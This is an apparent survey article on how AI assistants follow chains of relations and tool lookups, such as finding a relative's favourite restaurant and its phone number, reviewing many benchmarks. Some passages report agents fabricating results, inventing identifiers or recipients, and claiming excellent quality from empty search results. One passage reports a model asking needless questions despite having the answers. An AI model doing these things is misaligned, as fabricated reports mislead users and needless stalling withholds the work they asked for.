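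| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.0 | 29.0 | 39.6 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 30.4 | 44.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 19.7 | 36.3 | 23.7 |

The best scores were 53.0% and 56.9% with the correct links, and 40.4% and 39.8% with extracted ones. Using different models for the two stages helped only slightly. The best pair, DeepSeek-V3 for the search and Qwen3-8B for the call, reached 41.4% on the base set.

Skipping the search and putting the whole base graph in the prompt hurt small models badly. Qwen2.5-7B fell to 7.5%, even though the graph has only 147 links. Qwen3-32B barely changed, at 35.4%, so the search step may matter less for stronger models.

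### Do more hops make the task harder?

When given the correct links, six of the eight models in FamilyTool did better on the extended set, even though most requests in that set need an extra hop. This makes sense because the model only has to copy the last item on the path, however long the path is. The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that accuracy drops sharply as the number of hops increases.

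With extracted links, four models did better on the extended set and four did worse, and only Qwen2.5-7B fell steeply, so the results don't consistently show that an extra hop makes the path harder to find. The paper doesn't report accuracy by hop count, and the two sets mostly compare two hops with three, which is a narrow range for testing the claim.

*Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It uses questions of 2 to 10 hops about invented people, such as which city Alice's husband works in. To answer that, the model has to find that her husband is Bob, that Bob leads David's department, and that the department is in New York. Another statement gives the department's previous location, Chicago. Each user has about 13,000 such statements, and the system retrieves 20 at a time. With similarity search and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's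 accuracy fell from over 60% on 2-hop questions to about 20% on 10-hop questions.

Supplying the right statements helped a great deal, but accuracy was still lower on questions with more hops. On questions of 2 to 6 hops, accuracy averaged 32% with similarity search and 70% with the statements supplied. On questions of 7 to 10 hops, the figures were 22% and 57%. Unlike a model given FamilyTool's correct links, this one still had to connect the statements itself. Step-by-step reasoning was especially valuable here. Without it, the model got only 20% of the longer questions right, even with the right statements.

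### How errors multiply

Success rates multiply along a chain of independent steps, just as they do across the arguments of a single call:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Four steps that each succeed 95% of the time give 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

The formula fits KGETool's two stages closely. On the base set, Qwen3-8B's search found the right value for 75.6% of requests, and the model wrote the correct call 53.0% of the time when it had the correct links. The product of these rates is 40.1%, compared with a measured score of 40.4%. For seven of the eight models, the product is within two percentage points of the measured score. The stages behave much as the formula assumes because they are separate, and a model is unlikely to put the right value in the call if it never receives it.

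Multiplying per-hop success rates underestimates accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' long questions. A 60% success rate over two hops implies about 77% per hop and so about 8% over ten hops, but the measured rate was about 20%. Part of the difference may arise because a model can follow the wrong person and still name the right city if both people work there.

Failures are also not independent when several steps can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four steps fails 5% of the time. If all four always fail together, for instance because the family's records are missing, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same request, it succeeds 80% of the time. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 81%. This is close to the lower limit, so the formula is a cautious estimate when the steps are reliable.

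Multiplying the success rates for each step can overestimate how often a model gets every step right if those rates were measured under easier conditions. A model that follows one hop correctly 95% of the time may do worse on the fourth hop, when the results of three earlier searches are already in its prompt. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring each step only on requests where all the earlier steps went right. The product of those rates is exactly the chance that every step goes right, whether or not the steps are independent.

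### Did artificial names cause the failures?

FamilyTool uses placeholders for preferences, so Bob's favourite food is `food_0000`. GPT-4o did poorly even with the correct links, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its failure to recognise such names as valid values. It seemed to have trouble with the values in particular, since on the extended set it chose the right tool 82% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but got only 36% of calls entirely right.

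The placeholders don't seem to be to blame, because replacing them with real names, such as "fried chicken" for `food_0000`, lowered every model's score on the extended set. GPT-4o fell from 36.3% to 29.9%, and the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 56.9% to 49.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a drop in all eight models is unlikely to be chance.

One possible reason is that a model can only copy a placeholder, whereas it may shorten "fried chicken" to "chicken", which is wrong under exact match. The experiment shows no sign that artificial names lowered the scores overall, and they may have raised them. GPT-4o's poor result remains unexplained. On the base set, it scored higher with links from relation retrieval (32.7%) than with the correct links (26.3%), with placeholders used in both cases. This comparison may be unreliable, because the same table gives two other models identical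 scores, which looks like a copying error.

The placeholders did apparently make Qwen2.5-32B less likely to make a call. Replacing them with real names raised its call rate on the extended set from 79% to 84%. On the base set with the correct links, it made a call for only 76% of requests and often asked the user a question instead. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B made a call for 97%, inventing values if necessary.

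The smaller model scored higher on the base set, 47% to 42%, but the larger model was right more often when it made a call, about 55% of the time compared with about 48%. The larger model sometimes asked a question instead of making a call, which was needless because the answers were already in the prompt. Exact match scores a needless question as zero, the same as a call to the wrong restaurant, though Bob would probably prefer the question.

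### Searching a graph or searching text

An assistant could follow relations without a graph by storing "Alice is Bob's mother" and "Alice's favourite restaurant is Rosa's" as separate sentences and using similarity search. But Bob's request doesn't contain the name "Alice", so a single search may find the first sentence and miss the second.

Wang and colleagues tested this by turning each link of their graph into a short document. With ten documents per request, one retriever found the right value about as often as Qwen2.5-7B did by writing graph searches, but the tool calls based on its documents were still worse. The researchers suggest that irrelevant documents distracted the model, and that a path shows how the facts connect, while separate documents don't.

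Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. On questions of 2 to 6 hops with step-by-step reasoning, their graph method got 19% right, compared with 32% for similarity search and 36% for keyword search. FamilyTool's graph, however, is complete and correct from the start, and KGETool follows named links through it. Zhang and colleagues' system had to build its graph from thousands of statements, and it then chose entities and relations by their similarity to the question. They suspect that similar entities in the graph introduced noise. A graph therefore seems most useful when its links are reliable and the search follows them. Many families' contact lists already have reliable links, but facts extracted from old chats may not.

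Their step-by-step method also partly solves the problem of the missing name, because once the first search identifies Alice, the model can include her name in the second.

Another option is to keep the text and link records that concern the same thing. *ContextFact* (2026) gives the example of a question about John's children. Ordinary search finds a memory that names his son Kyle but misses his daughter Sara, who appears only in a memory about a family birthday trip. A shared entry for "John's children" connects the two memories and supplies both names. If a user asked an assistant to "Book cinema tickets for my kids", missing a child would produce a valid booking with one seat too few.

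### Preferences that change

A graph can hold Alice's old link to Luigi's alongside her new one to Rosa's. The simplest fix is to keep only the newest value for each person and relation. *TEPA* (2026) compares this with keeping both the old and new values, using lists of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones. Replacing the old value gave 89% accuracy on one-hop questions, and keeping both gave 58%.

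The rule depends on the assistant grouping facts correctly. If it stores Alice's favourite restaurant and her favourite cinema under a single relation, `favourite_place`, the rule will delete the restaurant, Rosa's, when she mentions a new cinema. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) documents this failure on two-hop questions. GPT-4o-mini separated the two groups of facts it needed for only 34 of 100 questions, and usually merged different relations into one. Deleting the supposedly outdated facts then lowered accuracy from 9% to 4%. When the model handled each hop separately, deletion raised accuracy by about 14 points. But on a longer list, the model extracted only 12% of the facts it needed for multi-hop questions, so the gain may not carry over to a large memory store.

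Some of the models' apparent weakness at combining updated facts comes from the tests, which sometimes mark an answer wrong for following their own rule that the newest statement wins. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that applies this rule without a language model and ran it on the same family of tests. It got 94% of one-hop questions and 66.5% of multi-hop questions right, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 90% and 60%. But for 60 of the 400 multi-hop questions, the expected answer depended on a fact that the list had already replaced. In one case, the list first gives India's capital as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, and the expected answer is New Delhi. Gemini got 8% of these 60 questions right, compared with 74% of the multi-hop questions that the program could solve.

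Results are similar with more natural records. For *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) generated messages and calendar entries for 100 invented people and put each person's full records in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% on facts from one app, 86% on facts that required both apps, and 73% on situations that had changed. The shares of questions it got fully right in all three runs were 85%, 59% and 31% for the same three categories.

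That last figure probably overstates how often an assistant would act on old information. One question is about a family that considered moving to an apartment but decided to stay and make their house more accessible. The sample answer correctly says the moving plan is out of date, but loses marks for leaving out some of the family's reasons. Across the models tested, 81% of errors on changed situations were omissions of this kind, and only 10% involved a wrong or outdated view of the present. A tool call that needs only the current address could still be correct despite many of these omissions.

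### Preferences that conflict

An older fact can still be true alongside a newer one, so the newest isn't always the right one to use. Alice may like Rosa's for lunch with friends and the Golden Dragon for family dinners. If Bob has a family dinner in his calendar tonight, the assistant can work out that he means the Golden Dragon. If nothing indicates the occasion, the assistant can't find out which restaurant he means by searching further.

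*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 cases that the available memories can't settle. In some, the right choice depends on a context that the request omits. In others, the person keeps switching between habits, or two sources conflict, such as a written insurance policy and an exception someone promised in conversation. Even with all the relevant memories in the prompt, models were better at noticing the conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking a useful question.

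Memory systems made the problem worse by keeping the main fact and losing the condition attached to it. If the record contains only "Alice likes Rosa's", the assistant can't determine that the preference applies to lunch with friends. A graph of simple links has the same weakness unless its designer adds a place to store the occasion.

### Finding the path in everyday records

An assistant on a phone is more likely to have contact cards, emails and calendar entries than a graph of a family's tastes, so it has to find the relations in those records. *ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple published in March, presents a test built around such records.

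The researchers invented five people and simulated about two weeks of events in each person's life. For each event, they generated the records it would leave, so a theatre trip might produce a calendar invitation, a confirmation email and some texts. This produced 622 items, including contacts, messages and call logs. Human writers then wrote 2,413 scenarios, and models could use 27 tools to search the records and act on them. Each scenario has a fixed current time, which determines what "last night" or "my next meeting" refers to.

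The researchers graded how hard it is to identify what each request refers to. Another language model then marked how fully the assistant completed the task, so these scores include partial credit:

| What the request refers to | Example | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct name | "Email John Appleseed" | 94% | 93% | 87% | 82% |
| One indirect reference | "Call my girlfriend" | 92% | 93% | 82% | 68% |
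| Several references, or a chain | "Text the person who emailed me last night" | 87% | 85% | 66% | 48% |

The strongest models scored only 7 or 8 points lower on the hardest references than on the easiest, while Qwen3-30B scored 34 points lower. Scores were much higher than on FamilyTool, but the models are newer and the marking is more lenient, so the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved.

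Xiu and colleagues identify argument writing as the main bottleneck. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.93 for finding information and 0.85 for filling in the values of calls that create or change something. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 and 0.63. Some of the gap between each model's two scores must come from the search, because a model that finds the wrong person will also fill in the wrong number. But Haiku's gap is so large that missed searches alone probably don't explain it.

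The test also includes 17 scenarios that lack necessary information. Completion scores fell for most models, by 15 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards acting. But the paper describes every request in this version as single-turn, and its instructions for single-turn requests tell the model not to ask for clarification. If those instructions applied here, the models may simply have been following them.

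*SPIEval* (Ye, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 250 phone tasks that draw on 4,335 records in ten apps. In a typical task, "Call my manager", the assistant has to identify the manager from meeting records, find the number in the contacts app, and learn from a note that the user prefers video calls. A task counts as a success only if every value is right.

On the 50 tasks that require a chain of searches, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74% right, GPT-5.5 got 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 69%, all at their highest reasoning settings. At its lowest setting, GPT-5.5 got only 41%. In another 50 tasks, the assistant had to choose between competing records, such as an old and a current phone number for the same person, and Gemini got 73% right and GPT-5.5 got 72%. The makers have since replaced all three models.

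Accuracy averaged 35.5% across all models, settings and types of task. It rose to 66.8% when the researchers put the relevant records in the prompt, which removed about half of the shortfall, compared with a third in Mem2ActBench. Showing all search results at once instead of five per page raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so few of the errors came from failing to open later pages.

A more likely problem is that the models stopped searching too soon. On average, each model made between 1.0 and 3.8 fewer searches on the tasks it failed than on those it completed. Ye and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept the first plausible record and act on it. In Bob's case, an assistant might find an old message in which Alice praises Luigi's and place the call, when one more search would have found Rosa's.

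## Getting a value from another tool first

The family's records may show that the restaurant is Rosa's but not include its phone number, since few people save a restaurant's number. The assistant can use another tool to search a business directory, which will have the number. Calling one tool to get a value that another tool needs is a *chained lookup*.

### From a name to a number

For Bob's request, the lookup takes five steps:

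1. Notice that `phone_number` has no value yet.
2. Find a tool that can supply one. A schema like the one for `call_phone` lists what goes into a tool but not what comes out. The model may have to work out from a description such as "Searches local businesses" that the results include phone numbers.
3. Call that tool. The search has arguments of its own, such as a name and a town, and the user may not have stated those either.
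4. Pick the right entry in the results, and the right field within it.
5. Carry the value into the next call unchanged.

Suppose the search returns this:

```json
{
  "results": [
    {
      "name": "Rosa's",
      "address": "12 Mill Road",
      "phone": "+442079460123",
      "delivery_phone": "+442079460188"
    },
    {
      "name": "Rosa's",
      "address": "3 Station Square",
      "phone": "+442079460157",
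      "delivery_phone": null
    }
  ]
}
```

All three numbers are valid arguments for `call_phone`. If the model picks the delivery number, it will reach the right restaurant but the wrong desk. Choosing the branch is harder, because nothing in the directory connects Alice with either branch. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an old message in which she mentions Mill Road. *Era by Eon* (2026), a test of workplace assistants, includes tasks like this. In one, two sales systems record different amounts for the same deal, and the assistant has to find evidence of which record the company relies on.

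If no record shows which Rosa's Bob means, the assistant can use the search results to ask him. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) recommends naming the details that tell the candidates apart, as in "Do you mean the Rosa's on Mill Road or the one in Station Square?"

The assistant can only ask this if the search returns both branches. Some tools return only the first match, without indicating that others exist. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes such a tool in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The tool looks up a customer by name and zip code. When the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code, it returned the wrong person. A version that returned every match led the agent to read both customers' profiles. Of the four versions they compared, only one avoided both changing and revealing the other customer's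 account. It withheld the customer's ID until the user gave a matching street. Returning every match is fine for a public restaurant directory but can expose private records.

### Skipping the lookup

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on simulated versions of personal and workplace apps, including Slack, Instagram, Notion and the Chinese workplace app Lark. A different team created FamilyTool. "MCP" stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

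The researchers' software built each task by picking a chain of tools that use one another's outputs. A language model turned the chain into an instruction and filled in realistic names and values. The researchers then removed details that people rarely state, such as a colleague's user ID, if the assistant could still find them. Human reviewers checked the tasks and removed anything else that the tools could supply. The final set has 173 tasks.

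Each task has several checkpoints, which a judge model scores separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 38.7%, and scored above 80% on only 10.4% of tasks. GPT-5 was next, averaging 37.0% and scoring above 80% on only 6.9%. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 91.5% of GPT-5's checkpoints, so marking errors can't explain the low scores. Both models are now old. The tasks also involve work such as summarising posts, so the scores don't measure lookups alone.

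In one of two examples in the paper that show how a lookup can go wrong, a user asks the assistant to tell their supervisor, Song Ke, about their condition and request leave. The information supplied with the task included Song Ke's user ID in Lark, but the user hadn't said which app to use. The assistant chose a different app, WeCom, sent the message to a recipient it had made up, and stopped. Wang, Niu and colleagues describe this as a failure to explore the available data. It also resembles the "retrieved but unused" errors in Mem2ActBench, because the right ID was already available.

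In the other example, a user wants Zhao to host a review meeting, and the assistant has her phone number. The calendar tool needs her internal Lark `user_id`, which the assistant can look up from the number with a separate tool, `user_batchGetId`. Weaker models often skipped this lookup and entered the phone number or an invented ID instead. Some of these runs ended in an error, and others stopped early. An error is better, because it gives the assistant a reason to go back and do the lookup.

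The researchers took these examples from a sample of failed runs and didn't count how often each kind of failure occurred. A small experiment in *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a study of factory software, suggests that invented identifiers can be common. Across 72 calls to tools that accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

Two simple remedies had mixed results in MCP-Persona. Cutting the list of 140 tools to those from the relevant apps changed five models' scores by between −0.6 and +4.1 points, so the long tool list was a minor problem. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a guide to Lark's tools raised its score on Lark tasks from 27.7% to 33.0%, but a similar guide to the social media app Rednote lowered its score on Rednote tasks from 31.3% to 28.1%.

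### Longer chains

Some requests need several lookups in a row. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025), in *CONFETTI*, measured how models cope with 109 conversations that human annotators wrote, playing both the user and the assistant. In one example, the assistant has to find an employee's ID before it can check how many days of holiday they have left. The table shows scores for four of the eleven models, with partial credit for text values that are close to the right ones:

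| Calls in a row | Number of examples | Nova Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 53% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 46 | 17% | 21% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 25 | 18% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 or more | 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which multiplies the scores of the individual calls. Claude scored 45% on single calls, so it would score about 21% on two in a row even if the second call were no harder, and 21% is what it got. The models also had an advantage over a real assistant, because the researchers put the correct earlier calls and results in the prompt before each call, so a mistake in the first call couldn't spoil the second.

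Command R+ scored zero on two calls, which is harder to explain because multiplication alone would give it about 20%. Ordinary wrong values are unlikely to account for failures on all 46 examples, so the model may have stopped calling tools once it saw a result, or the test's format may not have suited it. The table is weak evidence about current assistants because all these models date from 2024 or earlier and there are few examples of the longest chains.

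*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces FuncBenchGen, a more controlled test that generates puzzles from artificial tools. Each tool has a meaningless name, such as `func_yep`, and returns a three-digit number. The model starts with a few known values and must reach a target value by working out which tool's output fits which tool's input. If it enters a wrong value, the tool returns a random number instead of an error. Each puzzle is new, so the model can't have seen the answer in training.

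GPT-5 solved 72.5% of puzzles that needed five calls, 38.2% of those that needed ten, and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. If each call were as likely to succeed in a long puzzle as in a five-call one, GPT-5 would have solved about 53% of the ten-call puzzles and 28% of the twenty-call ones. Individual calls therefore seem to get harder as puzzles get longer.

How the calls depend on one another matters even more than how many there are. On ten-call puzzles, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% when the other calls all fed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% when values had to pass through four to eight steps in a row. By this measure, looking up nine restaurants separately should be far easier than following one long chain.

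For most models, accuracy fell sharply when unneeded tools accepted the same types of value as the useful ones, and so could plausibly belong to the chain. Unrelated tools had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did slightly better with them than without. In Bob's case, a second tool that takes a restaurant's name and returns its opening hours is more likely to cause errors than a weather tool.

Maekawa and colleagues also logged every faulty call. In 80% of GPT-5's errors, the model used a value that no earlier call had established, which is a failure at the first of the five steps. In the other 20%, the value was available but the model entered a different one. GPT-5 never called a tool that didn't exist. For the other six models, between 67% and 81% of errors involved values they hadn't yet obtained. These are shares of faulty calls, so repeated attempts at one hard puzzle can add many errors to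 the total.

The researchers then made each tool return a list of all the values found so far along with its own result. This gave the model no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success rate on five-call puzzles from 62.5% to 81.3%. The test was small, and those figures are consistent with 50 and 65 successes in 80 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. Still, the change is easy for a developer to try. After the directory search, the application could add a line such as "Rosa's, Mill Road: +442079460123" to a list that the model sees before each later call.

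### Choosing and copying the value

Yu and colleagues designed ParamBench to test only the last part of this process. The model receives the right tool and the results of earlier calls, and has to fill in the values. The 1,022 instances use 81 cloud-network APIs, which are interfaces that let software inspect and manage computer networks. Some instances come from real troubleshooting runs, and the researchers generated others from the tools' schemas. They identify three sources of difficulty:

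- *Deep nesting*: the value belongs inside several layers of lists and objects. One filter for network routes is a list of objects, each of which contains another list.
- *Conditional dependency*: one field determines whether another is necessary. For example, `NextHopId` is required only when `NextHopType` is `RouterInterface`. These rules usually appear only in the written description of the field, so a schema check doesn't enforce them.
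- *Cross-call derivation*: the value comes from an earlier tool's output. For example, one tool returns a network's ID, and the next needs that ID to list the network's switches.

Bob's request needs this kind of derivation, where one tool call supplies a value for another, though nothing here involves relatives or favourite restaurants. Conditional dependencies also occur in everyday tools. For example, a delivery service might need a pickup point only if the customer chooses to collect. Deep nesting probably matters less for an assistant that makes phone calls and books tables, because those tools tend to have simpler parameters.

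A fixed rule sorts the instances into five levels. It uses four numbers: how deeply the required fields are nested (*d*), how many fields depend on another field (*c*), how many values come from earlier tools (*t*), and how deep those values sit in the earlier output (*e*). Each instance gets the first level whose conditions it meets:

| Level | Conditions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | d = 0, c = 0, t = 0 | 102 |
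| L2 | d ≤ 1, c = 0, t ≤ 1, e = 0 | 198 |
| L3 | d ≤ 2, c = 0 | 208 |
| L4 | d ≤ 3, c ≥ 1 | 256 |
| L5 | Anything else | 258 |

The levels are a poor guide to how hard a chained lookup is. They take earlier tools into account, but the upper levels mostly reflect the structure of the parameters. Bob's call has one simple parameter and one value from an earlier tool, so it could never rank above L3, however hard the right number was to find. An instance can reach L5 without using any earlier output. The paper's own L5 example, which converts Beijing time to UTC, doesn't seem to fit the rule. Its four arguments have no nesting, so it should be at L3 or L4.

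Yu and colleagues tested four frontier models on 293 of the instances, and on an adapted version of an older test called NESTFUL. Exact match was below half in every case:

| Exact match (%) | ParamBench, no examples | ParamBench, three examples | NESTFUL, no examples | NESTFUL, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 41.3 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
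| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5 | 38.9 | 27.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2 | 39.2 | 27.4 | 31.0 |

Many of the failed calls on ParamBench were mostly right. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest exact-match score without examples but the highest field-level F1, at 77.2%. The real task is harder in one respect, because a real tool may return dozens of fields that the next call doesn't use. For instances from real runs, the researchers removed those fields from each earlier result.

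The 33.4% on NESTFUL probably understates the model's ability because of NESTFUL's design. Taken at face value, it suggests that a leading model filled in two thirds of calls wrongly even after someone had picked the tool for it.

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 1,800 sequences of calls in which one call's output becomes another's input. About three quarters are maths word problems. In one, an artist paints a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide, and the model has to find the circle's radius. The expected solution uses four calls, which find the poster's area, divide it by 2, divide the result by pi, and take the square root. Each call has a label, and the next call uses that label to refer to its result, as in `$var_0.result$`. The software then replaces the reference with the number. An assistant could pass on the restaurant's phone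 number in the same way.

A problem like this has more than one correct solution, since the model could divide by pi first and then by 2. In the original test, GPT-4o matched the whole expected sequence 28% of the time but reached the right final answer 60% of the time. In Yu and colleagues' version, the model fills in one call at a time and has to match the expected arguments, so a correct step from a different solution could count as wrong. Without examples, it may also be unclear whether the model should write a number or a reference such as `$var_0.result$`. Three examples raised Claude's score by nearly nine points, which suggests that some of its errors came from the unclear answer format.

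In older work on choosing between fields, Xiong and colleagues replaced the field names in tools' results with meaningless labels such as `Object_1`. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, values then differed from the original run 18.3% of the time, compared with 18.8% when the researchers changed only the style of the names, for instance by joining words with underscores. Most of these differences are therefore probably ordinary variation between runs. A model can often recognise a value by its appearance, so it may not need the field's name. That won't work for Rosa's, because the main number and the delivery number look alike.

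### When the first tool gives partial or wrong data

An assistant can copy a value correctly and still fail because the first tool returned the wrong information. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this a *silent failure* when the call appears to succeed, the information isn't good enough for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the problem. For example, a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the assistant treats them as the full set. If the directory returned only its first page, Alice's branch might be missing, and the assistant could call the other branch without any sign of a mistake.

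An empty result can be just as misleading. *The Semantic Training Gap* describes a case where someone asked for defect trends at a factory's bonding station. The model invented a plausible identifier for the station, and the search found no records under it. The model treated the missing records as an absence of defects and reported that the station's quality was excellent. Similarly, a search for a misspelled restaurant name could lead an assistant to tell Bob that Rosa's has closed.

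Once a wrong value has entered the chain, models often fail to question it. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents often noticed when they had called the wrong tool and switched to another, but tended to trust the result and carry on when they had called the right tool with a wrong value. Wrong values lowered success rates by more than 12% in most cases, compared with less than 8% for wrong tools. Larger models were much better at recovering from empty values but hardly better at recovering from wrong ones.

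Agents are much less likely to make up a value when the first tool reports its own failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents made up results in as many as 38% of runs when a faulty tool returned partial data, but usually reported the problem honestly when the tool refused outright. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers to about a tenth. Developers who control the first tool can also make it return an explicit error or a note that more results exist.

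*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, a test of 1,106 tasks in which tools time out, change their output, return conflicting results or fail in other ways. The assistant can work around every fault and still reach the right answer by retrying, checking or using another tool. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, succeeded on 51.3% of tasks. Average accuracy was 42% when the calls could run side by side and 37% when each depended on the one before.

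The type of fault affected success more than the order of the calls did. When a tool returned the right answer in an unexpected format, models succeeded 58% of the time on average. When the arguments changed on their way to the tool, for instance because software dropped one or replaced it with a default, they succeeded only 26% of the time. In that case, the assistant may have written the correct value but received a result for a different one.

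Tian and colleagues then tested whether the models had failed to notice these problems or couldn't fix them. On a sample of 200 tasks, they gave five models another chance after each failure. Ten more rounds of attempts raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while telling the model what was wrong raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Models could often work around a fault once they knew about it. A real assistant has nobody to tell it what went wrong, so the larger gains are best read as what clear error messages might achieve.

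Many tools don't provide such messages. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research APIs and found that 11 responded to at least one plausible mistake as if nothing were wrong. For example, some ignored a filter with the wrong name. A directory that ignored a misnamed town filter could return a Rosa's in another town.

The paper proposes having the software that runs the calls check each result and withhold any that fails. Without this protection, agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the study's tests. Attaching a warning to the suspect result barely helped. Withholding it reduced wrong answers to 1.7%, but left the agent with no answer rather than the right one. In Bob's case, the assistant would make no call until it had searched again or asked him which Rosa's he meant.

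## Inferring a preference the user never expressed

An assistant may need several searches to find Nadia's address or Alice's favourite restaurant, but both are on record somewhere, while some other values aren't recorded at all. Suppose Omar has used his assistant to book a cheap restaurant, visit a free attraction and rent a compact car. Now he says, "Book a flight for my trip." The flight tool has a `flight_class` parameter, but Omar has never booked a flight through this assistant or mentioned which class he likes. Most people who saw his three earlier bookings would still guess economy, because he seems to like saving money.

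A *latent preference* is a lasting taste that the user never states, so the assistant has to infer it from past choices. If Omar had said "I always fly economy", the assistant would mainly have to find that sentence and use it. When it has to infer his taste, it can find every relevant booking and still infer the wrong preference, because the same bookings fit other explanations. For example, Omar may have rented a compact car only because he was driving through narrow streets.

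### What a preference can settle

Even if Omar is thrifty, that fills in only part of the flight call. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes arguments that determine what the user does from those that determine how they do it. The destination and date belong to the first group and change with each request, so three past trips to Lisbon don't show where Omar is going next. Price range, flight class and a heater's energy-saving mode belong to the second group, because a person tends to make the same choice each time.

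The researchers set three conditions for a preference that can fill such an argument. It has to affect choices in several tools, so that a restaurant booking can be evidence about a flight. It has to vary between people, because otherwise one default would suit everyone. And it has to last from one session to the next.

Some arguments are hard to place in either group. The study treats going alone as a preference, so an assistant would fill in `passengers: 1` for a user who usually books one seat. But the number of passengers seems closer to a fact about the trip. If Omar usually travels alone but is taking his daughter this time, a guess based on his past trips would leave her without a ticket.

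### Recall, induction and transfer

Yoon and colleagues published their test, MPT, in April 2026 and revised it in October. It has 4,695 cases based on 459 histories, averaging 15 sessions each. The sessions come from three existing collections of dialogues and smart-home commands. The test covers five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy saving and going alone. Nineteen people judged which values express a preference about cost or party size and agreed with the researchers 89.7% of the time on cost and 97.4% on party size.

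The cases fall into three types, depending on how often the history contains the value that the call needs:

- *Recall* (1,375 cases): the value appears repeatedly. Omar has flown economy several times.
- *Induction* (1,944 cases): the value appears once. Omar has flown economy once, which could have been chance, so the assistant needs support from his other bookings.
- *Transfer* (1,376 cases): the value never appears. Omar's only relevant choices involve restaurants, attractions and cars.

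Some requests come with earlier conversation, which may already establish that Omar is flying from London to Paris. Others consist only of "Book a flight for my trip", so the score depends entirely on what the model infers from the history. On these requests, with the full history in its prompt, GPT-5 scored 52.7% F1 on recall, 48.1% on induction and 21.2% on transfer. It therefore did nearly as well with one past example as with several, but much worse with none.

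The researchers tested five models: GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the full history with four existing memory methods and with PRefine, a method of their own. The table shows average F1 on requests without context:

| What the model receives | Recall | Induction | Transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2% | 39.2% | 17.5% | 35.3% |
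| Similarity search | 31.4% | 30.4% | 15.2% | 25.7% |
| Mem0 | 40.8% | 37.3% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| LangMem | 44.6% | 43.0% | 16.5% | 34.7% |
| A-Mem | 64.0% | 55.6% | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| PRefine | 77.6% | 71.7% | 32.3% | 60.6% |

Three of the four existing methods did worse on average than giving the model the full history, and all four did worse on transfer. The main reason is probably that these methods look for records similar to the request, while the useful evidence may be in a different kind of record. In the fish-tank example, the evidence of Omar's thrift is in a restaurant booking. Each booking is also weak evidence by itself, so a system that returns five records may leave out most of the pattern, while the full history contains all of it.

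Two differences in the set-up may have widened the gap. Similarity search covered only what the user and assistant had said, while the full history also included the tool calls, where values like `price_range: cheap` appear. The instructions with the full history were to give the most likely value, while those with the memory methods were to fill in a value only if there was reasonable support. A model that received five irrelevant records and followed the second instruction would sensibly leave the flight class blank and get no credit for it.

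When requests came with context, the same four methods beat the full history, averaging 60.9% to 63.3% compared with 58.2%. These requests also test whether the model can pick out what the user has just said, and a long history probably makes that harder.

A model can fail a transfer case by misjudging the user's taste or by not seeing how that taste applies to a new tool. Two other tests help separate these problems. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, GPT-5 read the past actions of agents working for ten invented users and wrote a profile of each user. On average, the profiles covered 51.67% of the users' true preferences, so about half were missing before anyone tried to apply them.

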